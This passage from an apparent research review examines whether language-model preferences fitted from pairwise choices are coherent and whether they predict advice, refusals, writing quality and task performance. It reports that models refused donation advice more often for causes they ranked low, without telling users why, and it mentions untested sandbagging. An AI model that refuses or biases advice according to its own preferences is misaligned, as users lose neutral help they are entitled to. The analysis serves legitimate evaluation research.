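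Their check on presentation order doesn't cancel out position bias, because in each of the eight conditions the item that comes earlier in the researchers' list always appears in the same position. Suppose a Bradley–Terry chooser gives a mug, a kayak and a parrot scores of 0, 1.5 and 2.5, adds a bonus of 2 for being listed first, and always sees them in that order. The mug then beats the kayak 62 per cent of the time (log-odds 0.5), the kayak beats the parrot 73 per cent of the time (log-odds 1), and the parrot beats the mug 62 per cent of the time (log-odds 0.5), which is a cycle. Averaging over both orders restores the ranking of parrot, kayak and mug.

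The main test averages over both orders, but it also pools the four wordings, so a model that ranks the items differently under each wording would fail it. Position bias could explain the results in the eight separate conditions, and different rankings under different wordings could explain the pooled result. The cleanest check would average over both orders within a single wording. Chawla and colleagues construct an order-averaged version of the data, but their table of excess deficits covers only the eight fixed-order conditions.

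They write that they adapted the null model from work by Singh and Davidov, but the Borda curve seems to be largely their own. Singh and Davidov study comparisons with numerical results, such as the margin in a football match, and use the sum of squared residuals to test whether one score per item explains the results. They leave choices between two options for future work. In one example they add a cyclic pattern of size β to an ordering of size α, so that the comparisons have values α + β, α + β and 2α − β. The strong form holds if α is more than 2β, and the weak form holds if α is more than β/2. A cyclic part can therefore break the strong form while still being much too small to change any majority.

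The Borda curve is also an approximation. Two items that beat nearly everything else have similar win rates, even if one almost always beats the other. The curve gives this pair roughly the same probability as two middling items whose win rates differ by the same amount, though the middling items might be nearly tied. Chawla and colleagues justify the approximation for scores close to their average. It is least accurate for a decisive model, whose scores are far apart, and the error could make the simulated deficits too large or too small.

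### Fitting several orderings

To test whether several orderings describe the answers better than one, Chawla and colleagues fit a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models. Each model has its own scores, weight, and share of answers decided by a coin toss. For each answer, the mixture draws one ordering with probability equal to its weight. They summarize the weights as an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ π ln π), where π is the weight of each ordering. Two orderings with equal weights count as 2, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 count as about 1.4.

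In the table, the first number in each cell is the excess strong-form deficit, and the second is the effective number of orderings. An asterisk marks fits in which the sampling procedure didn't converge properly.

| Model | Jokes | Moral Machine | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.012 / 2.0 | 0.026 / 3.9 | 0.017 / 2.2 | 0.019 / 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.024 / 1.6* | 0.078 / 4.9 | 0.017 / 3.0 | 0.021 / 4.1 |
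| Gemma 4 31B | 0.011 / 3.1 | 0.033 / 1.0 | 0.011 / 1.0 | 0.031 / 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.028 / 1.0 | 0.086 / 1.9 | 0.024 / 1.0 | 0.041 / 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.058 / 3.5* | 0.092 / 2.4 | 0.063 / 4.9 | 0.077 / 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.038 / 1.9 | 0.039 / 2.8* | 0.030 / 3.0 | 0.055 / 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.017 / 1.0 | 0.086 / 2.9 | 0.0002 / 1.1 | – / 3.0* |

The two numbers often disagree. On half-lives, OLMo 3 has one of the largest deficits in the table but needs only one ordering. All nine fits with an effective number of orderings of 1.1 or less have a significant excess deficit in the fixed-order conditions. A mixture with only one ordering satisfies the strong form, so it can't explain those deficits. Position bias could, because it would appear in the fixed-order conditions and mostly disappear in the pooled answers that Chawla and colleagues use to fit the mixture.

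The highest counts also need caution, because values of 4.9 are almost at the limit of five and the fit might have included more orderings if the limit were higher. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. It failed when the orderings were many and similar, or when most answers were random.

Chawla and colleagues compare the mixture with a single Bradley–Terry model on held-out pairs, using the five-fold split described earlier. The mixture has about 250 free parameters and the single model has 49, but testing on unseen pairs removes the advantage of fitting the training data more closely. In most cases the mixture had an equal or lower mean squared error. Its gains were largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations. Five of the seven language models had more than one effective ordering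 on jokes, so finding several orderings didn't reliably improve predictions.

The results show that a single ordering with equal noise fails to capture something predictable in the answers, at least on two of the tasks. They don't show that this is a second ordering, because Chawla and colleagues compare the mixture only with Bradley–Terry models. The obvious alternative to test is a Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each item, which would have about 100 parameters.

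Chawla and colleagues concede that they can't tell correlated noise from a mixture of orderings without modelling the correlations. Suppose a kayak, a canoe and a mug have average scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise in the kayak's and canoe's scores has a correlation of 0.9, most of it cancels when the model compares those two. If the mug's noise is independent, the model picks the kayak over the canoe 87 per cent of the time, the canoe over the mug 64 per cent of the time, and the kayak over the mug 76 per cent of the time. The strong form fails because 76 per cent is less than 87 per cent, even though the model has only one set of average scores. Chawla and colleagues also note that nobody has checked their fitted orderings independently, for example by looking at the models' written reasoning.

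Singh and Davidov had the same difficulty with football. They analysed the difference in expected goals, a measure of the quality of each team's chances, in the 2022–23 English Premier League season. One score per team failed to explain the results (p < 0.001). But each pair of teams had played only two matches, and a standard variable selection method found no cyclic triads, while their own method found three, including one with Liverpool, Chelsea and Manchester United. Their simulations also showed that detecting a departure from a single ordering takes far less data than identifying the correct alternative.

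### Denver

Chawla and colleagues illustrate their mixture with Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States. Two of the orderings fitted to DeepSeek-R1's answers about population, with weights of 29 and 12 per cent, place Denver third, nearly level with New York. The ordering with the largest weight places it 41st out of 50. They report that 13.8 per cent of the triads that include Denver break the strong form, compared with 5.7 per cent of all triads. In their appendix, the overall rate for DeepSeek-R1 is 42 per cent, so they presumably counted violations in two different ways.

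As a simplification, suppose Denver ties with New York in 41 per cent of answers and ranks 41st in the rest. Suppose also that another city always ranks 20th. New York always beats the 20th city, which beats Denver 59 per cent of the time. New York beats Denver in the 59 per cent of answers where Denver is 41st and in half of the others, or about 80 per cent in total. This triad violates the strong form, which requires 100 per cent, but satisfies the moderate form.

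A single ordering in which Denver has a large variance gives the same three numbers. For example, New York could have a score of 1.7, the 20th city 0.46 and Denver 0, with a standard deviation of 2 for Denver and almost no noise for the others. New York then beats Denver with probability Φ(0.85), or 0.80, and the 20th city beats Denver with probability Φ(0.23), or 0.59. Denver's large variance might reflect the model's uncertainty about how big the city is.

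The two explanations predict different results for the other cities. If DeepSeek-R1 switches between two rankings, Denver should beat each city between 4th and 40th place about 41 per cent of the time. If it has one uncertain estimate, Denver's win rate should rise steadily as the other city gets smaller. A researcher could check this by plotting Denver's win rates against the other cities' ranks, without fitting a new model.

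### Consistent scores for facts

Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B needed only about one ordering for city populations. Gemma 4's fitted scores correlated strongly with the logarithm of the real populations, and Qwen 3.6 had the smallest excess deficit of any model on any task. These fits would be excellent in a utility study, but the models were asked which city has more people, so their answers don't show that they value large cities. The scores are estimates of size, so a consistent score need not be a preference. If a model answers "Which would you prefer?" by judging which outcome people would approve of, the fit could be just as good, and the scores would again be estimates of a fact.

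Several orderings may not reflect several values either. City populations have one correct ranking, yet four of the seven models had between 2.2 and 4.9 effective orderings of them. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to "structured confusion", meaning persistent mistakes about particular items. They interpret the orderings in moral and aesthetic tasks as competing values, but the statistics alone can't distinguish the two explanations. A model with two orderings of joke quality might have two standards for what is funny, or it might misunderstand some of the jokes in some of its answers.

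The results on moral dilemmas give some support to their reading, because they can be compared with human choices. Answers from many people split into three orderings. The largest, with a weight of 59 per cent, protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. Another, with 26 per cent, protects doctors and executives instead. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, whose rank correlation with the largest human one was 0.68. Gemma 3 12B, from the same developer, had two main orderings that matched neither of these patterns, and the researchers could not interpret them clearly. The overall rankings of the two Gemma models had a correlation of only 0.06.

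### Why cycles can still be rare

Mazeika and colleagues found that triads form cycles less than 1 per cent of the time in the largest models, while Chawla and colleagues reject, in almost every case, a single ordering with equal noise. Both results can be true, partly because they measure different things. The counterexample at the start of this section breaks the strong form by nine percentage points, but with 20 answers per pair its majority answers would form a cycle only about once in 10,000 attempts. The Denver triad also breaks the strong form without forming a cycle. A model could have many such violations and still have a cycle rate of almost zero.

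The lists of items also differ. Mazeika and colleagues drew triads from 500 outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid, so few random triads contain three outcomes that the model values about equally. Chawla and colleagues used 50 jokes, or 50 people crossing a road, which are much harder to rank. The chooser with five tiers would look almost perfect on its full list but incoherent on 50 items from a single tier.

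The figure of less than 1 per cent also applies only to the largest models, whereas Chawla and colleagues tested much smaller ones. Of these, OLMo 3 7B, the smallest, had the highest excess deficit on all four tasks, and Gemma 4 31B had a lower one than Gemma 3 12B on each. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, because Qwen 3.6 35B had one of the highest deficits on the Moral Machine.

With 19,600 triads to average over, the test can also detect violations too small to matter. Qwen 3.6's excess deficit on city populations was statistically significant but only 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points, which would hardly change any prediction. OLMo 3's excess on the Moral Machine was 0.092. An average shortfall of about nine percentage points across all triads is large enough to distort the gaps between scores, and the majority answers probably form a cycle in some of those triads.

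## Whether a well-fitting utility model predicts behaviour outside the choice questions

High held-out accuracy does not show that a utility model predicts behaviour outside the choice questions, because the test questions have the same format as the ones used for fitting. Similarly, someone who predicts a friend's answers to questions like "Would you rather eat salad or chips?" 95 per cent of the time may still be wrong about what he orders for lunch, because his answers could follow one consistent ranking and his meals another.

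To test whether utility scores predict other behaviour, a researcher has to fit the scores first and then observe something other than answers to the choice questions, such as the advice a model gives or the quality of its essays. She should use separate conversations and avoid telling the model to act on its preferences, because otherwise it may just be following instructions. She also needs a control to show that the behaviour can change at all. If the scores matter outside the choice questions, larger utility gaps should go with larger differences in behaviour, and a model's own scores should predict its behaviour better than another model's scores do.

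### Promising preferred outcomes for good work

Zhou and Ackerman's experiment comes closest to this design. All 28 fits described earlier passed their minimum accuracy of 0.85. They then gave the seven models four writing tasks: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. They presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two texts without seeing the promise, and they could declare a tie.

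The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. The same judges detected clear differences when the prompts varied in other ways:

| Difference between the two prompts | Text counted as winning | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred outcome | Preferred | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| A plea for maximum effort, or none | Plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
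| "You are a world-class essayist" or "a skilled essayist" | World-class | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | Harmful | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The upper end of the first interval is 3.6 points above one half, while the plea for effort added 26.8 points. The average effect of the promised outcome, if any, is therefore probably less than a seventh as large as that of the plea. The plea is a lenient test of the judges, though, because models are trained to follow instructions. It made the failure reports about 66 words longer and the essays about 17 words longer, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. The judges can notice this kind of difference, but they could still miss a subtler effect of motivation.

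The result for harmful outcomes shows that a promised consequence can affect the writing. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that the models had probably been trained to avoid and removed outright refusals before comparing the texts. The models may have written worse because they didn't want the harmful outcome, or their refusal training may also have affected the texts they did write. The fitted utilities can't distinguish these explanations because the ranked outcomes didn't include the harmful causes.

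Wider utility gaps had no reliable effect either. Each extra unit of gap multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03 (interval 0.93 to 1.14). When the researchers sorted the comparisons into ten groups by gap, the win rates ran from 46.9 to 57.3 per cent, with the highest in the widest-gap group. With about 386 decided comparisons per group, that rate is 2.9 standard errors above one half. If the comparisons were independent, at least one of ten groups would stray that far by chance about 4 per cent of the time, so this is a weak hint of an effect at the extremes. A repeat using only the top and bottom few outcomes of each ranking would test it, although Zhou and Ackerman deliberately sampled whole thirds so that the result wouldn't depend on a few outliers.

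### How much a larger-number rule could explain

In three of the four domains, every outcome states how many people or animals are saved, so models could reach high accuracy by choosing the larger number. The numbers would then work like the tiers in the earlier example. Even if a model's preferences between outcomes with equal numbers were arbitrary, the fitted scores would be about 83 per cent accurate if three numbers appeared equally often, and 95 per cent accurate if ten did.

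The rule could account for nearly all of the accuracy on religions, which averaged 0.986. Within each religion, species or country, the fitted utility almost always rose with the number saved (average rank correlation 0.9998). Anyone who values lives would rather save more of them, so this pattern doesn't make the preference crude.

The rule does much worse on animals. Qwen3.6 Plus ranked saving 60 cockroaches among its three worst outcomes and saving one human among its three best. On countries, all seven models had outcomes with 60 people saved in their top three and outcomes with one person saved in their bottom three. The number clearly matters there, but the ranking also depends on the country.

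The policy outcomes don't include a number saved, yet average accuracy on them was still 92.1 per cent. A coarse political sorting could explain part of that accuracy, since at least five of the seven models put a nationwide abortion ban in their bottom three. But sorting the policies into two equal groups, with arbitrary choices within each, would give an accuracy of only 75 per cent. The policy result is therefore the best evidence in the study that the models have a fairly detailed ranking. Policies are also the domain where a number rule can't explain why the promised outcomes failed to motivate the models, and wider utility gaps didn't lead to significantly more wins there either.

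### What the null result leaves open

Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost. They turned reasoning on only for the essay task, where the promised outcome still made no difference. In side checks on coding, the models solved 57.7 per cent of problems when promised a preferred outcome, 59.5 per cent when promised a dispreferred one and 57.3 per cent with no incentive. Zhou and Ackerman found no consistent advantage from promising preferred outcomes in mathematics or image generation either.

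All of these experiments test whether a reward makes a model perform better. A model could have a preference that affects what it recommends, or which tools it uses, without working harder for a reward. It might also not believe the reward is real. A model told that a sponsor will save 1,000 lives if its essay wins has little reason to think that anyone will be saved. Even a person who cared a great deal about those lives might ignore such a promise.

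Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured this way aren't desires that motivate models, so preferences that look misaligned aren't necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion fits their data if "motivate" means "improve performance". The second needs evidence about other ways a preference could affect users.

### Naming a favourite in free text

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether fitted utilities also predict a model's answers to open-ended questions, where it isn't limited to two options. For example, they asked which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire if it could save only one. They then checked whether the model had named the option with the highest fitted utility. The share of answers that did so rose with model scale and passed 60 per cent for the largest models. They conclude that models increasingly use their utilities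 to guide decisions, even in unconstrained settings.

A score of 60 per cent is hard to judge without knowing what score to expect if the model's choices followed its utilities. Suppose five paintings have Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. Extending the Bradley–Terry model to several options gives each painting a probability of e^θ divided by the sum of e^θ over all five. If the language model's choices followed these scores with the same noise as in the pairwise questions, it would name the top painting 43 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. If the top painting led each of the others by 3 units, the model would name it 83 per cent of the time. A result of 60 per cent would therefore be higher than the utilities predict in the first case and lower in the second.

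Agreement between the two kinds of answer also doesn't show that the utilities guide the free choice. A model might name the most famous painting in both formats. Fame predicted a good part of the film preferences that Jee and Shaw measured, and it would influence free-text answers just as easily. The open-ended test does show that the ranking holds when the format changes, which forced choices alone can't show. But the model is still describing what it would choose in an imagined situation, so the test is closer to rewording the question than to observing what the model does.

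### Advice, refusals and task performance

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested three kinds of behaviour in five unnamed frontier models. They first had each model choose between 72 possible donation recipients in all 2,556 pairs, five times per pair, and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. As a check, each model also ranked 36 of the recipients in a single answer. The two rankings had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

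Slama and colleagues separately asked models which of two entities a user should donate to. Ratings derived from the answers had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with the preference ratings. By the arcsine formula, this corresponds to ordering roughly 89 to 94 per cent of pairs the same way. A strong link is unsurprising, because "Which should I donate to?" is close to "Which do you prefer?" The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, and the researchers concede that this may have given the models implicit permission to use their own preferences. The correlations were lower, at 0.80 to 0.91, when the models divided $100,000 among 36 entities, a task less similar to stating a preference.

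Refusals are a better test because the model doesn't choose between the entities when it refuses. The researchers repeated the pairwise donation questions without their techniques for discouraging refusals, and counted the attempts needed to get each answer, up to 100. Every model needed more attempts for entities it ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three models called the choice the user's personal decision in 51 to 61 per cent of refusals about the least preferred quarter of entities, compared with 96 to 99 per cent for the most preferred quarter. A user asking about a cause the model ranks low would therefore be refused more often, without being told why.

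The link between preferences and behaviour almost disappears when the model has to do a task. Slama and colleagues gave models yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ dataset and told them that correct answers would earn a donation for a named entity. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the entity, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. One model showed the opposite pattern, though on the larger of the two question sets the result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. The other two showed no significant relationship.

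Even the model with the correlation of 0.64 was only slightly more accurate for the entities it preferred most (89.5 per cent of questions correct) than for those it preferred least (88.9 per cent). With 9,427 questions per entity, a difference this small can still produce a consistent ranking.

We can put this result on the scale that Zhou and Ackerman used. Suppose the model answers the same question once for a preferred entity and once for a dispreferred one, and we count only the cases where one answer is right and the other wrong. If the answers are independent, the preferred side wins

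(0.895 × 0.111) / (0.895 × 0.111 + 0.889 × 0.105) = 51.6 per cent

of the time. That lies well within the interval of 48.7 to 53.6 per cent from the writing experiment. The positive result on BoolQ and the null result on writing are therefore compatible, and both leave room for only a very small effect on performance.

Slama and colleagues also tested longer tasks in which models used tools. They compared each model's five most and five least preferred entities on 53 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench. They found no significant differences, but the tests were too weak to detect an effect as small as the one on BoolQ. Five runs per task and entity gave 1,325 runs per group for GAIA and 400 for Cybench. If a model solves about half the tasks and the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 percentage points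 for GAIA and 3.5 for Cybench.

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak link between preferences and performance. Training models to be helpful may push them to do well regardless of their preferences, or the preferences may be learned associations that affect judgments but not effort. If the first explanation is right, preferences might appear more strongly in ambiguous situations or in models with less helpfulness training. The study did not directly measure sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the results don't cover a model that plans how to promote what it prefers.

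None of the correlations shows that the preferences cause the advice, because both could come from an entity's reputation in the training data. A researcher could examine this with the borrowed-scores baseline, by predicting one model's donation advice from another model's preferences. If the borrowed scores predicted the advice as well as the model's own scores did, the link would probably reflect what both models learned about the entity's reputation.

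### Choosing a task and having to do it

A hypothetical choice has no consequences for the model. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose a task and then carry it out, and they call the resulting preferences revealed rather than stated. In one experiment, the models picked one of two questions and answered it. In another, they picked one of two work assignments from GDPval, a benchmark based on real occupations, and began it. The researchers cut these replies off after 300 tokens, without telling the models beforehand.

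Some of the choices would be hard to guess from the models' training as helpful assistants. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would probably not want to hear.

The strongest evidence that the models' preferences are linked to other behaviour comes from free writing. Wang and colleagues let the models write about anything they liked, then used a language model to create 20 questions that would elicit similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these questions to all nine categories of real questions from Quora, so what the models wrote freely predicted what they later chose to answer. Style may explain part of this preference, because the models generally preferred well-written questions and the generated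 questions may differ in style from the real ones. The researchers tried to reduce this difference by varying the length, grammar and capitalization of the generated questions.

They also replicated the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that coherence increases with capability. On the Quora questions, the share of triads whose answers formed a cycle fell as models scored higher on a general index of capability, with a correlation of −0.67. But they calculated cycles from the raw choices, and they randomized the order of the two options instead of cancelling out its effect. Position bias then looks like incoherence, as it did for the chooser that always says "A". Several models had strong position biases. The largest was in Llama 3.3 70B, where the bias multiplied the odds of picking the work assignment listed first by 257.

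When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest biases, the correlation on Quora questions was −0.60 among 14 models, but the rank correlation was only −0.43 and no longer significant. On work assignments, the correlation was −0.25 among 13 models, which was not significant. They prefer the figures for all 20 models because a model with intransitive choices is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for describing what models choose, but a weaker habit of picking the first option isn't evidence of better-organized values. The replication is fairly convincing for questions and doubtful for work assignments.

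This study gives the choices a real consequence, but it mostly doesn't test whether one behaviour predicts another, because the model still gives its choice as a letter on the first line and then does the task it picked. The model might answer a question it preferred no better than one it avoided.

### Preferences in questions and in games

Economists often use short, one-off questions to measure how much people care about others, and experiments have shown that people's answers correlate with their behaviour in strategic games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether this also holds for language models. It estimates how much weight each model puts on its partner's payoff, the environment and inequality, once from such questions and once from the model's moves in games.

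The weight on the partner's payoff was larger when estimated from the questions than from the games. Every model also put a high weight on the environment in its answers, but the estimates from the games were substantially lower. The weight on inequality was close to zero in both settings. A researcher who had only the answers would therefore overestimate how much the models' concern for the environment affects their play. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) also compares stated and revealed preferences and, according to Wang and colleagues, found that models have only moderate internal coherence.

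### Comparing the strength of the links

| Study | What the scores or weights came from | What they were compared with | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Forced choices | Favourite named in free text | Over 60% agreement in the largest models |
| Slama and colleagues | Preferences between entities | Advice on which of two to fund | Correlation 0.94–0.98 |
| Slama and colleagues | Same | Division of $100,000 | Correlation 0.80–0.91 |
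| Slama and colleagues | Same | Refusals to give donation advice | Correlation 0.57–0.83 |
| Slama and colleagues | Same | Accuracy on reading questions | Mixed, with differences under 1 point |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Forced choices | Quality of writing for a promised outcome | 51.2% win rate, consistent with chance |
| Wang and colleagues | Choices of questions to answer | Topics of free writing | Similar questions preferred by nearly every model |
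| *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* | Answers to one-off questions | Moves in strategic games | Much lower weight on the environment in games |

The fitted utility scores predict behaviour best when the new task also asks the model to evaluate the options, as donation advice does, and worst when the task's content is unrelated to the preference. This suggests that the scores describe how a model judges outcomes, not how hard it works for them. The writing experiment is therefore only partly reassuring, since a biased judgment can harm a user who asks for advice even if the model writes equally good essays for every cause.

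The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, different things to rank and different measures of strength. No model in the table has had its advice, refusals, writing and actions with tools all predicted from one set of fitted utilities. A study that did this could show whether the link between utilities and behaviour weakens because the kind of behaviour changes or because the models do. It could also measure how consistent each behaviour is when repeated, so that a weak correlation caused by noisy behaviour wouldn't be mistaken for a missing link.
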